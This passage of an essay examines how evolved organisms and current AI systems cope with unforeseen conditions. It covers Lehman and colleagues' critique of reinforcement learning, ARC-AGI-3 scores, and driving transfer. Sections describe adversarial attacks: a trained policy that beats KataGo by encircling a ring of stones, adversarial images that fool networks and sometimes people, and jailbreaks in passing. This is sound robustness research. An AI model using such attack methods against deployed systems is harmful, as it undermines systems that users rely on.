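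AI systems that learn from text provide another reason for caution. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that the content of a problem affects how these systems reason, in tests that include Wason's puzzle. Language models have no ancestors who needed to avoid cheaters, so the finding suggests that learning can produce content effects without a specialised program from natural selection. It is not evidence against an evolved ability in people, because the models may have picked up the pattern from human writing.

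Even if Cosmides is right, specialised abilities explain only a limited kind of robustness. A rule about tattoos and cassava root is new, but exchange is very old, so the problem is like the goals in Parter and colleagues' simulations that combined familiar parts in new ways. Cosmides and colleagues say that specialised procedures can be useless or harmful outside their domain, which is also how an evolutionary trap works. Nine in ten people failed when the problem used letters and numbers, where the content gave no help.

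### Simple rules for judgement

Some psychologists think that people cope with uncertainty by using simple rules that fit their surroundings. In a 1999 book, Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their research group described one such rule, called take-the-best. Someone guessing which of two cities is larger starts with the most reliable clue, such as whether a city is a national capital. If only one of the two is a capital, they choose it and ignore everything else. Otherwise, they go on to the next clue.

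The group compared this rule, take-the-best, with multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues together, on 20 real data sets. On the cases used to fit both methods, regression was right 77 per cent of the time and take-the-best 75 per cent. On new cases, take-the-best was right 71 per cent of the time and regression 68 per cent. Regression had overfitted, like the gene networks in Kouvaris and colleagues' simulation, because it had more quantities to estimate and was therefore more affected by accidental patterns in the data.

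However, the new cases came from the same datasets as the old ones, so the comparison measures generalisation without a distribution shift. If the most reliable clue stops working, a rule that relies on one clue at a time may do worse than one that combines many. For example, a mayfly that treats polarised light as a sign of water can mistake an asphalt road for water, because asphalt also reflects polarised light.

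*Robustness in a Variable Environment* (Gluck, McNamara and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the trade-off with an imaginary animal looking for food. The environment varies from 0 to 10, perhaps according to how quickly prey arrive. The animal's behaviour also has a setting from 0 to 10, such as how strongly it prefers known food sources to exploring. At a setting of 4, the animal does best when the environment is at about 2 but fails catastrophically when the environment moves to 3. At a setting of 9, it performs more steadily across environments but poorly at the low end. An animal that can measure the environment and adjust its setting does better than one fixed at either setting, but measuring takes time and extra machinery, and the measurement may be wrong.

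According to this model, choices that look mistaken in an experiment may come from a rule that protects people in other conditions. But researchers could explain almost any mistake this way, so they need to test the rule in those other conditions. Gluck and colleagues also note that scientists and engineers, unlike natural selection, can use theories to prepare for conditions they can imagine but have never experienced.

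### Building causal models

A causal model represents what will happen if someone acts, not just which things tend to occur together. For example, students who spend the least time on their problem sets often get the highest grades, because able students finish quickly and also get good grades. Someone who knew only the pattern might advise a struggling student to work less, but someone with a causal model could see that this would not help.

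Lange and Kording (2025) argue in *Causality in the human niche* that causal models help people generalise to new situations. Objects of similar types tend to have similar effects, so a person who understands cups can guess how a bowl will behave. Most everyday events also have only one or a few important causes when people describe them at the right level. To explain a broken vase, it is usually enough to know that the cat knocked it off a shelf, without knowing the stresses on its molecules. People can therefore build rough models quickly, test them by acting, and make new ones when the situation changes.

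The tendency to look for causes sometimes leads people to see them where there are none. Lange and Kording nevertheless think it is adaptive for creatures who must act in a complicated and open-ended world. They review research and infer from features of human life which abilities would suit it. Their argument gives good reason to think that causal reasoning is useful, but it is weaker evidence that selection favoured a general capacity for it, because a useful habit of thought can also come from learning or from other people.

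*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much people's success in an unfamiliar situation depends on what they already know. The researchers designed a game in which a small figure has to collect a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and a hostile creature. They did not tell players the goal. They changed how the game looked, or how its controls and ladders worked, without changing its layout or the shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version, and anyone who finished within 30 minutes received a dollar.

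| Version of the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Objects shown as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Objects with misleading pictures, such as fire for a ladder | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Textured space, and every platform and ladder different | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
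| Objects hidden among identical-looking decoys | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues removed | 20 minutes | 40 |

In the original game, nearly all the players reached the key before the door. When plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of the 120 did. Players no longer knew what the objects were for, but they could still see which ones were worth investigating. With decoys added, they could no longer see that either, and performance fell further. Knowing that keys open doors mattered less than knowing that distinct objects are worth exploring and that similar-looking things behave alike.

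With all the visual cues removed, players moved around almost at random. Many gave up, and Dubey and colleagues had to raise the payment to $2.25 to encourage people to continue. They don't report how many quit. Since people who quit never solved the game, the average of 20 minutes probably understates how hard it was. This version still had normal gravity and arrow keys. When the researchers reversed gravity and scrambled the keys as well, they found it extremely hard to finish the game themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

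To check whether the altered games were simply harder to see, the researchers trained a reinforcement-learning program on a smaller game with similar changes. The program started without knowledge of objects, keys or ladders, and most of the changes made no significant difference to its performance. But it needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked similar, which the researchers attributed to the design of its neural network. It needed about four million actions to finish the smaller game, compared with about 3,000 for a person.

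This experiment counts against the idea that people can quickly work out any unfamiliar situation without prior knowledge. They were fast in the original game largely because their existing knowledge happened to fit it. But the experiment is still evidence for a more modest kind of causal reasoning, in which people combine old knowledge to guess how a new situation works and then test the guess. They could do this as long as the game kept some familiar regularities.

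Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another game by Dubey and colleagues, a robot could walk to a princess, but hidden rewards lay elsewhere. All 30 players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

The experiment does not show whether the players' knowledge was evolved or learned. Infants seem to have some notion of objects by two months, start to group things by similarity at three to five months, and learn to recognise particular objects quickly at around 18 to 24 months. Dubey and colleagues point out that this order roughly matches how much each kind of knowledge helped in the game. Early development may reflect an evolved basis, but infants could also learn some notion of objects in two months. Players must have learned what a key is for, and those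 who know that games have goals learned it from a culture that makes games.

### Culture and stranded explorers

Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich argued in 2011 that individual intelligence cannot explain how people came to live in almost every habitat on land. They pointed to European explorers who became stranded in places where local people lived well. If intelligence were enough, the explorers should have worked out how to survive.

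In 1846, sea ice trapped Sir John Franklin's two ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. The crews had large stores of food and some experienced polar sailors, but all 129 men on the expedition died. The Netsilik Inuit lived in the same region by building snow houses, wearing caribou-skin clothing and hunting seals through holes in the ice. When Roald Amundsen's expedition spent two winters on the island from 1903, his men learned from the Netsilik how to dress and travel, and most of them came home safely.

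In 1861, Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of supplies at Cooper Creek in Australia and began to eat nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people used as food. The traditional preparation reduces a substance in nardoo that destroys vitamin B1. The explorers did not prepare it this way, and they grew weaker although they had plenty to eat. Burke and Wills died, but King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in and fed him.

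These cases show that intelligent adults can fail to find solutions that their neighbours use every day. They are a poor measure of how often this happens, because writers remember expeditions that ended in disaster. Franklin also had to feed well over a hundred men in a place that supported small groups of hunters, while Amundsen had six companions. Disease may have weakened Franklin's crews too. Amundsen's success is evidence for the value of local knowledge, but the smaller size of his party probably explains part of the contrast.

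A 2019 laboratory experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues tested more directly whether culture can improve a solution that nobody understands. People adjusted weights on the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a track faster, then passed their latest designs and results to the next person in a chain of five. The wheels got faster along the chains, but people's understanding of what made them faster did not improve. The task was simple, and everyone could measure success immediately. Many cultural practices, such as preparing food in a way that prevents an illness that develops slowly, have effects that are much harder to notice.

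Culture depends on evolved abilities. A learner has to pay attention to other people, choose whom to copy, infer what they are trying to do and remember steps whose purpose may not be obvious. Many animals spend their lives near skilled members of their species without building up anything like Inuit technology. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich accept this and think selection shaped the human capacity to learn from others. Pinker gives individual reasoning a larger role. He argues that intelligence, social life and language evolved together, since knowledge is worth more to people who can trade it and cooperate. People also use reasoning to overcome the defences of plants and animals, for example with traps.

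Culture best explains how people cope with conditions that are new to them but familiar to others. Knowing how the Netsilik hunt seals in the Arctic would not have helped anyone survive at Cooper Creek in inland Australia. When a condition is new to everyone, culture can supply tools and ideas to recombine, but someone still has to work out which ones apply.

### Images made to fool machines

People's eyesight works well in conditions that their ancestors never met, such as driving at night, and for years it seemed immune to adversarial images, which are altered to fool neural networks. To make one, a program calculates how each pixel affects a network's answer, then changes many pixels slightly in whichever direction makes the wrong answer more likely. The network may then call a picture of a cat a dog, although people still see a cat.

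In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues altered photographs to fool ten networks at once, after giving each network a filter that imitated the blurring of the human eye. For the main test, they changed no colour value by more than 32 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. They showed 38 people each photograph for about 63 milliseconds, followed it with random patterns, and asked them to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog. For comparison, they showed unaltered photographs and photographs in which only the alteration was turned upside down, which hardly affected the networks.

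Many people judged the altered photographs less accurately than unaltered ones: 29 of 35 for cats and dogs, 19 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 21 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. Accuracy was also lower than with the upside-down alterations, a stricter comparison, for 22, 16 and 23 people respectively. Another test used slightly larger alterations and offered only wrong answers. For example, people shown an aeroplane altered to resemble a dog chose "dog" over "cat" more often than chance. This suggests that the alterations pushed people towards a particular answer, rather than only making the picture harder to recognise.

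The first experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) had the same numbers of people and probably used the same data. The alterations raised the error rate by an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down ones. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, was 0.66, and psychologists usually call 0.5 a medium effect. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the results vary.

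In later experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used smaller alterations and let people look for as long as they liked. Each experiment had nearly 400 participants, who saw two slightly different versions of the same picture, such as an omelette, and had to choose the one that looked more like a cat. With changes of at most two steps in 255, the effect size was about 0.2. In one of the experiments, people made the intended choice 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. A neural network that was not used to make the images did so 85.3 per cent of the time.

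Not all adversarial images affect people in this way. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people's agreement with machines was weak and varied greatly between people and images. Some of the agreement came from educated guesses based on features such as colour, and overall agreement dropped almost to chance when the researchers controlled for details of the experiment. That criticism applies less to the omelette test, because people's answers about the same pair of pictures changed depending on which animal or object they were asked about.

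Human vision is clearly more robust to these images than the networks were, but the comparison favours people because the researchers could calculate exactly how to fool a network, which nobody can do for a brain. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the brain's feedback connections, which the networks lacked, may protect people when they have enough time. But they leave open the possibility that people are highly vulnerable to other images researchers do not yet know how to make.

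### From survival to truth

Natural selection plausibly explains why people judge well whether a branch will hold their weight, because mistakes could kill them. It less obviously explains how anyone could be good at quantum mechanics. Cosmides and colleagues point out that the world seems flat and motionless to the human mind and objects seem solid, and scientists took centuries to overcome such intuitions. *Iconic logic* also uses quantum theory to illustrate how evolution rewards survival rather than truth.

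Pinker's answer to Wallace is that people can reuse old abilities on abstract subjects. For example, they can use their ability to think about moving objects to imagine electricity as a flow, and their ability to think about places to imagine time as a line. They can then combine these metaphors to form new ideas. This could explain how abstract thought is possible, but not why so much of it is correct, since combining metaphors can also produce false beliefs such as astrology.

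The philosopher Alvin Plantinga has argued since the 1990s that the problem extends to every belief. Selection acts on behaviour, he says, and false beliefs can produce useful behaviour if they come with suitable desires. A man who meets a tiger might want to pet it but believe that the best way to pet it is to run away. He would survive just as well as someone who knew that tigers are dangerous. Plantinga concludes that if evolution happened without God or anything like God, the chance that human minds are reliable is either low or impossible to estimate. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to distrust all their beliefs, including the belief that evolution was unguided.

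He calculates that if someone has 1,000 independent beliefs, each as likely to be false as true, the chance that at least three-quarters of them are true is less than 1 in 10⁵⁸. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption of independence is doubtful. The same eyes, memory and habits of inference produce thousands of beliefs, and people use each belief for many purposes. A man who thinks that running away is a way of petting tigers will survive his first encounter, but he may also think it safe to leave his children with a tiger. He would need a separate lucky error for each new situation, while a true belief about tigers works in all of them.

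This reply makes it likely that selection favoured fairly reliable beliefs about things that affected survival in many different ways. It does not extend to the structure of atoms, because errors about atoms had no such effects. For such subjects, people rely on experiments, measuring instruments and criticism, which can correct mistakes that unaided judgement would miss. Discussion alone can help a great deal. In a 1998 study by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9 per cent of students working alone solved Wason's puzzle, compared with 75 per cent of small groups. Discussion works well for this puzzle because people can recognise the right answer once someone explains it. The motion of the Earth was harder to settle, and most people believed for thousands of years that it stood still, with little effect on their survival.

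## How current AI systems handle unforeseen conditions

Lehman and colleagues suspect that AI systems fail in new situations because of the standard mathematics of machine learning, and not only because developers lacked the right data. They argue that this mathematics describes a closed world, in which everything that can happen is already in the training data or in the developers' description of the task. Developers train a system to do as well as possible in that closed world, then release it into a world that keeps changing.

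Lehman and colleagues write about Knightian uncertainty, which here means situations nobody could have foreseen, and want systems that succeed in them or at least fail gracefully. They think the whole field neglects this uncertainty, but they focus on reinforcement learning, which looks for the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that earns the highest score. They published the argument in January 2025, and AI systems have changed a great deal since then.

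### Four conditions in evolution

Natural selection involves no forecasting, yet it has produced animals, such as the zebra mussel, that cope with unfamiliar places. Lehman and colleagues attribute this ability to four conditions.

A lineage that cannot survive a change disappears, however long it has lasted. Trilobites lived for more than 200 million years before better-adapted animals, such as early jawed fish, drove them into decline. Evolution keeps producing different ways of living, from enormous reptiles to small mammals, and Lehman and colleagues liken each to a bet on the future. Organisms also create new conditions for one another. For instance, the high branches of trees gave the ancestors of giraffes a new source of food.

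The last condition is a search space without fixed limits. Mutations can change any part of an organism, including the way it learns. Mammals have fear responses that are triggered by simple visual features with very little processing, because reacting slowly to a predator can be fatal. A typical neural network performs the same sequence of calculations on every input, whether or not there is time for it.

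Lehman and colleagues call this process "diversify-and-filter", and they think markets and science work in much the same way. They contrast it with "anticipate-and-train", the usual method in machine learning, in which developers collect many problems, add variations they can imagine, train one policy on all of them and deploy it. The policy can practise each problem thousands of times before deployment. Under diversify-and-filter, problems arrive one after another, and anything that fails when it first meets a problem is eliminated.

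This contrast is useful, but the four conditions are a hypothesis for which Lehman and colleagues report no experimental test. A lineage may have lasted because it was lucky or because its environment changed little. In Parter and colleagues' simulations, populations that had evolved under varied goals had no advantage when the new goals had nothing in common with the old ones. Lehman and colleagues also do not claim that programs modelled on evolution are already more robust. They note that most of these programs, too, search for the best solution to a fixed problem, and that their populations soon become uniform.

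The AI industry also resembles diversify-and-filter. Companies release competing models, users find the failures, and developers revise or withdraw the models that do badly. Lehman and colleagues see a similar process in researchers' trials of many variants of neural-network components, though there people do the searching. Their criticism therefore applies better to a single trained model than to the series of models it belongs to.

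### What reinforcement learning rewards

In reinforcement learning, the program receives a reward after each step, and training usually looks for the policy with the highest expected return, *G*:

*G* = *R*₁ + *γR*₂ + *γ*²*R*₃ + …

Here *R*₁ is the reward for the next step, *R*₂ the reward for the step after that, and so on. The discount factor *γ* is at least 0 and less than 1, so later rewards count for less.

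With a discount factor of *γ* = 0.99, a reward that comes 100 steps later counts for 37 per cent of its value, and one that comes 1,000 steps later counts for about one part in 23,000. A robot that acts ten times a second takes 1,000 steps in less than two minutes. If it could gain one point now by causing 10,000 points' worth of damage 1,000 steps later, doing so would increase its total discounted reward, because the damage would count for only 0.43 of a point.

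Lehman and colleagues call this a fixed time horizon. The weight never reaches zero, though, and developers can choose a higher discount factor. With *γ* = 0.9999, the damage would keep 90 per cent of its weight. But values so close to 1 can slow training down, and it is hard to work out which of thousands of earlier actions led to a result. Some methods avoid discounting by maximising the average reward per step. The theory behind them often assumes that the program can recover from any mistake, but a car cannot recover from driving off a bridge.

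Evolution has no discount factor, but the contrast is weaker than Lehman and colleagues suggest, because selection also gives little weight to rare dangers. In the earlier example of plants and frost, the unprotected lineage grew faster in the long run if frosts were rare enough. A lineage can die out however long it has lasted, but this helps only the lineages that happen to be prepared.

Developers also usually divide training into episodes, such as one walk across a room, and treat each episode as a fresh start. A robot may then learn to strain its motors to finish slightly faster, because the wear hardly matters within one episode, even though it adds up once the robot is in use.

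Lehman and colleagues also mention Russian roulette. Suppose a program earns 10 points for each round it survives and loses 30 if it dies. With one bullet in six chambers, it averages 3.3 points a round, so if every round starts afresh, the best policy is to play. A machine that could not restart after dying would have only a 16 per cent chance of surviving ten rounds, and once dead it could earn nothing more. A developer who noticed the problem could raise the penalty for dying above 50 points, so that playing would lose points on average.

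Lehman and colleagues object to that kind of repair because it works only for dangers the developer has thought of. Researchers can train a policy to do well in the worst case, to vary less in its results or to tolerate sensor errors, but in each case somebody has to specify what can vary and by how much. Training with noisy sensors may help a car in fog, but it does little to prepare the car for a kind of vehicle that did not exist during training.

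Protecting a system against foreseen dangers can increase the damage from unforeseen ones. Lehman and colleagues cite the American mortgage crisis of 2007, which came partly from financial models built on the assumption that large numbers of risky loans would not fail together. Carlson and Doyle's simulated forests were similarly vulnerable when sparks began to fall in new places.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) builds on this argument but proposes keeping optimisation for well-defined problems, while an open-ended search for novelty runs alongside it and supplies new solutions and goals. This seems to fit the evidence better than choosing between the two, since optimisation may still be the best tool for most of what a machine does, even if it handles surprises poorly.

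### Mushrooms and probabilities

Even a policy that has learned its training examples perfectly can make a dangerous guess about a new one. Lehman and colleagues imagine a program that decides whether to eat mushrooms. In training, cap size and thickness are enough to separate edible species from deadly ones, and a neural network learns a boundary between the two groups. It would then classify an unknown species as edible if its measurements fell on the edible side. Lehman and colleagues think the program should leave such a mushroom alone, because the species is new and a mistake could be fatal.

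An economist might reply that this is still a matter of probability. Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty and treated people as if they gave a numerical probability to every conceivable event, and a program could do the same. Suppose a meal gains 1 point and death loses 1,000, and the network estimates from the known species that the mushroom has a 99.95 per cent chance of being edible. Eating it then gains about half a point on average. But if the program also includes a 1 per cent chance that the new species does not follow the old pattern, in which case it is as likely to be deadly as edible, eating it loses about 4.5 points on average and the program should refuse.

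Probabilities can therefore produce the caution that Lehman and colleagues want, but the 1 per cent came from a person's judgement, not from the mushrooms in the training data. Lehman and colleagues accept that a network can output a probability for any input, but they see no theoretical reason to trust that probability when the input is far from anything in training.

Researchers have built classifiers that detect when an image belongs to none of the categories they were trained on, but detecting something new does not determine what to do next. In the mushroom example the choice is easy, because leaving a mushroom alone is nearly always safe. Waymo's cars in San Francisco also acted cautiously by waiting for confirmation at dark traffic lights, but some of them blocked the road.

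Some precautions help in many situations without anyone having to predict them. Lehman and colleagues mention an aircraft that carries more fuel than its route requires. The extra weight makes every ordinary flight slightly less efficient, but the fuel gives the pilot more choices after almost any surprise. A policy trained only on ordinary flights would probably learn to carry less.

### Data, scale and reasoning

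The strongest reason to doubt the argument is the success of large models, which developers trained with the methods it criticises. A situation is new to a system only if nothing in its training data resembles it closely enough, and data drawn from much of the internet covers an enormous range of situations. If developers keep adding data and parameters, perhaps very little will remain unforeseen.

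Lehman and colleagues call the failures of current models "a moving target" and accept that, for many everyday purposes, a system may not need to handle Knightian uncertainty if its training covers enough similar cases. They also suggest that much language-based behaviour may be interpolation (filling in between known examples) at a very abstract level. But they claim that scale alone still leaves a gap. In early 2025, they could point to invented references, mistakes in long tasks and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get round a model's safety training.

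Another reply is that current models can adapt during use. A model's parameters stay fixed after training, but examples or instructions in a prompt can still change how it handles a task, which researchers call in-context learning. Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they can try an idea, find a mistake and start again. This resembles how people in Dubey and colleagues' experiment guessed how an unfamiliar game worked and then tested the guess.

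Lehman and colleagues doubt that training AI systems to adapt solves the problem of unforeseen conditions. Their example is meta-learning, in which developers train a program on many related tasks so that it will learn new ones quickly. If the new tasks come from the same range as the old ones, the best policy is to identify the kind of task and apply the solution already learned for it, so the program never has to learn how to learn something unfamiliar. They also doubt that reasoning solves the problem, because a model can reason carefully from a mistaken picture of the world, and its reasoning may itself fail in circumstances unlike those in its training.

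It is an open question whether AI models can learn to handle surprises in ways that their training objective does not reward, but there are some grounds for optimism. The text that models learn from includes human reasoning and discussions of uncertainty, so a model might pick up such methods from it. There is also a precedent in people, who sometimes overcome the biases that evolution gave them.

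### Games without instructions

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to measure whether a system can acquire skills that its training data hardly covers. Lehman and colleagues cited language models' long-standing difficulty with these puzzles. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-3, which consists of turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it.

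At least some people with no prior knowledge of the games solved each of the 135, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The best AI model scored 0.37 per cent, and after ARC Prize rescored the results in April, the highest score was 0.50 per cent. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a known game with the help of software that people had written for it, but zero on an unfamiliar game with the same software.

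The scoring exaggerates the gap somewhat. For each level, it divides the number of actions a skilled first-time human player needed by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. An AI that finished every level but took three times as many actions as the human would score 11 per cent, and one that took fewer actions than the human would get no extra credit.

Scores then rose quickly. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5, 1.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September under the same standard conditions, and 99.9 per cent under different ones.

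The two Astra scores differ because they come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses older material when the record gets too long. ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at six reasoning settings.

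| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, the reasoning setting hardly mattered. Most of Astra's failures in the Standard harness therefore seem to have happened because it lost track of earlier work, not because it could not discover the rules. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels when it kept its reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol's overall score rose from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent in OpenAI's own test.

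Which score to use depends on the comparison. The Standard harness treats all companies' models alike, so 62.7 per cent is the score to compare with 0.50 or 7.8. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, wrongly compared 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8. But people remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the score with the adapter is arguably the fairer one to compare with theirs. Chollet accepts general-purpose settings available to all of a company's customers, but not software written specially for the test. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels.

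Later results support the same conclusion, and model size alone does not explain them. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November, scored 100 per cent with an adapter, and that a small company, Tufa Labs, won ARC Prize's own competition in December with 72.56 per cent. The runner-up finished 1.40 percentage points behind, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). The winning programs are open source and run without an internet connection. An earlier entry by Tufa Labs used a model with 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. According to ARC Prize, the team found that its hand-built tools made the results worse. The team credited better underlying models and the use of images as well as text.

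These results are strong evidence against the claim that systems trained by current methods cannot handle new tasks. In less than a year, a test that people found manageable went from almost impossible for AI systems to nearly solved. It is less clear how new the tasks were. Although the games were unfamiliar, ARC Prize had previewed an early version of the test in the summer of 2025, so developers could have trained their models on similar puzzles.

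There is some evidence that Anthropic trained Opus 5 on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same type, though his test cannot identify what data Anthropic used. If he is right, part of the progress on ARC-AGI-3 came from developers anticipating a type of puzzle, rather than particular puzzles, and training models on it. One private benchmark is weak evidence, and the article gives no Witness score for Astra.

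ARC Prize describes the ARC-AGI-3 games as having deterministic rules, closed-ended goals and a tightly bounded scope, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games rely only on basic knowledge that people share, such as how objects behave. When Dubey and colleagues removed most such regularities from a game, people did very badly too. The ARC-AGI-3 games include nothing like a rule that changes after months of use, or a rival who studies the player to exploit its habits.

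Current systems are also inconsistent, even in ordinary work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions in a test on spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. The remaining 37.5 per cent includes questions it sometimes got right. Occasional errors accumulate over a long task. A program that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and cannot correct its mistakes, has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without an error.

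### Driving in another country

Lehman and colleagues thought it "exceedingly ambitious" to expect a driving system trained only in the United States to work in Britain without further training, an ability called zero-shot transfer. People regularly do this when they hire a car abroad.

The British company Wayve trained a neural network to drive using data mainly from British roads, and began testing it in the San Francisco area in 2024 with a safety driver. Wayve reported that after training on about 500 hours of American driving data, collected over eight weeks, the system drove almost as well there as in Britain. Wayve then took it to Germany and reported that, before any local training, the system drove better there than it had at first in the United States.

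This result lies between the two positions. The system needed local data to drive as well on American roads as it had on British ones. But 500 hours is little for a company with a fleet of cars, though it is more than a year of practice for a person who drives an hour a day. The better start in Germany also suggests that experience of two countries helped in a third. The figures come from the company, and a safety driver can prevent the failures that matter most.

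Waymo has prepared for new countries more gradually. In 2025 it sent cars to Tokyo, where people drive on the left, and had local drivers operate them manually to collect data. In October 2025 it announced that it planned to carry passengers in London the following year and that human specialists would be behind the wheel at first. This anticipate-and-train approach may be the right way to introduce a dangerous machine, but it provides no evidence about how the cars would manage without the preparation.

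The comparison with human drivers is not quite fair either. A British visitor to California already knows that traffic keeps to the right, can read the signs, and has years of experience with people, weather and roads. Driving on the right is therefore not an unforeseen condition for her, nor would it be for a driving system given the same information in advance.

### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

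An opponent can look for conditions that make a system fail, whereas the new conditions in driving and in ARC-AGI-3 are not designed to do so. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed how much difference such an opponent makes in the board game Go. They targeted KataGo, a program that had learned mainly by playing against itself and was far stronger than any human player.

"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes a program trained to play against a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo and rewarded for winning. It eventually won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although its training took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It was still a weak Go player that human amateurs could beat easily. Its main method was to lead KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surround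 the ring. KataGo seemed not to detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones.

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur player, learned the method and in early 2023 won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo without computer help during play. Millions of games of self-play had evidently included too few positions of this kind for KataGo to learn to handle them, perhaps because a strong player would rarely create one.

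KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues from the same research group tested that defence and two others. They trained KataGo against a series of new attackers, each of which had learned to beat the previous version, and they built a Go program around a different type of neural network. The defences stopped some of the known attacks, but newly trained attackers won 91 per cent of their games against the program with the added positions, 81 per cent against the one that had faced a series of attackers, and 78 per cent against the one with the different network.

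Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. The defended programs had learned to recognise particular rings but not the general point that a ring of stones can be captured, which a human player understands after seeing it once or twice. They failed to generalise even though the game's rules never change and a program could in principle examine every position. This is also evidence against the idea that superhuman average performance brings robustness.

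However, the attackers could play as many games as they needed against a copy of KataGo that never changed. Few opponents in life have this advantage, and nobody has it against a human player, just as nobody can calculate exactly how to fool a human eye. KataGo is also a narrow system with no general knowledge to fall back on, so its weakness may be poor evidence about models that can reason in words.

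The trial with a series of attackers is the closest of these cases to Lehman and colleagues' idea that organisms create novelty for one another. Each attacker gave KataGo a new problem, and KataGo adapted, yet the next attacker still found a way to beat it. But the trial pitted one defender against one attacker at a time, and the attackers mostly used similar methods. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the training needed more diversity.

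## Engineering trials that copy biological mechanisms

Tseng and colleagues tried to make KataGo more robust by training it on more kinds of attack. Engineers can also take a mechanism that seems to help organisms and build it into a machine. The most informative trials of this kind expose the machine to disturbances its designers did not prepare it for.

### Vehicles with overlapping jobs

Whitacre and Bender's simulated cells were more robust when their proteins had partly overlapping functions (degeneracy) than when groups of proteins were interchangeable (redundancy). In *Evolutionary Mechanics*, Whitacre, Rohlfshagen and colleagues (2011) applied the same idea to planning a fleet of military vehicles.

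Each vehicle could do two kinds of task and had ten units of time to divide between them. In the redundant fleets, any two vehicles had both tasks in common or neither. In the degenerate fleets, they could also have just one in common. A program gave each fleet ten scenarios with different demands, let the vehicles shift their time between tasks until no shift helped, and scored the fleet on the demand it left unmet. It then spent thousands of generations varying the mix of vehicles and keeping the better fleets. Both kinds of fleet started out redundant and had the same number of design options.

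The researchers first chose conditions that suited the redundant fleets. If some vehicles did tasks A and B, any rise in demand for A came with an equal fall in demand for B, so those vehicles could switch tasks. The redundant fleets learned to meet every demand, and the degenerate fleets usually did. In new scenarios with the same pairing of tasks, the redundant fleets often still met every demand but occasionally did badly. Many degenerate fleets also fell short, but by less.

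Then the researchers dropped the pairing, so that demand could move from any task to any other. Both kinds of fleet did worse, but the redundant ones did much worse. As in the simulated cells, vehicles with overlapping abilities could make up a shortage through a chain of substitutions, even if no single vehicle could do both the task that lost demand and the one that gained it. When the researchers replaced all the scenarios and let the fleets evolve again, the degenerate fleets improved faster than they had the first time.

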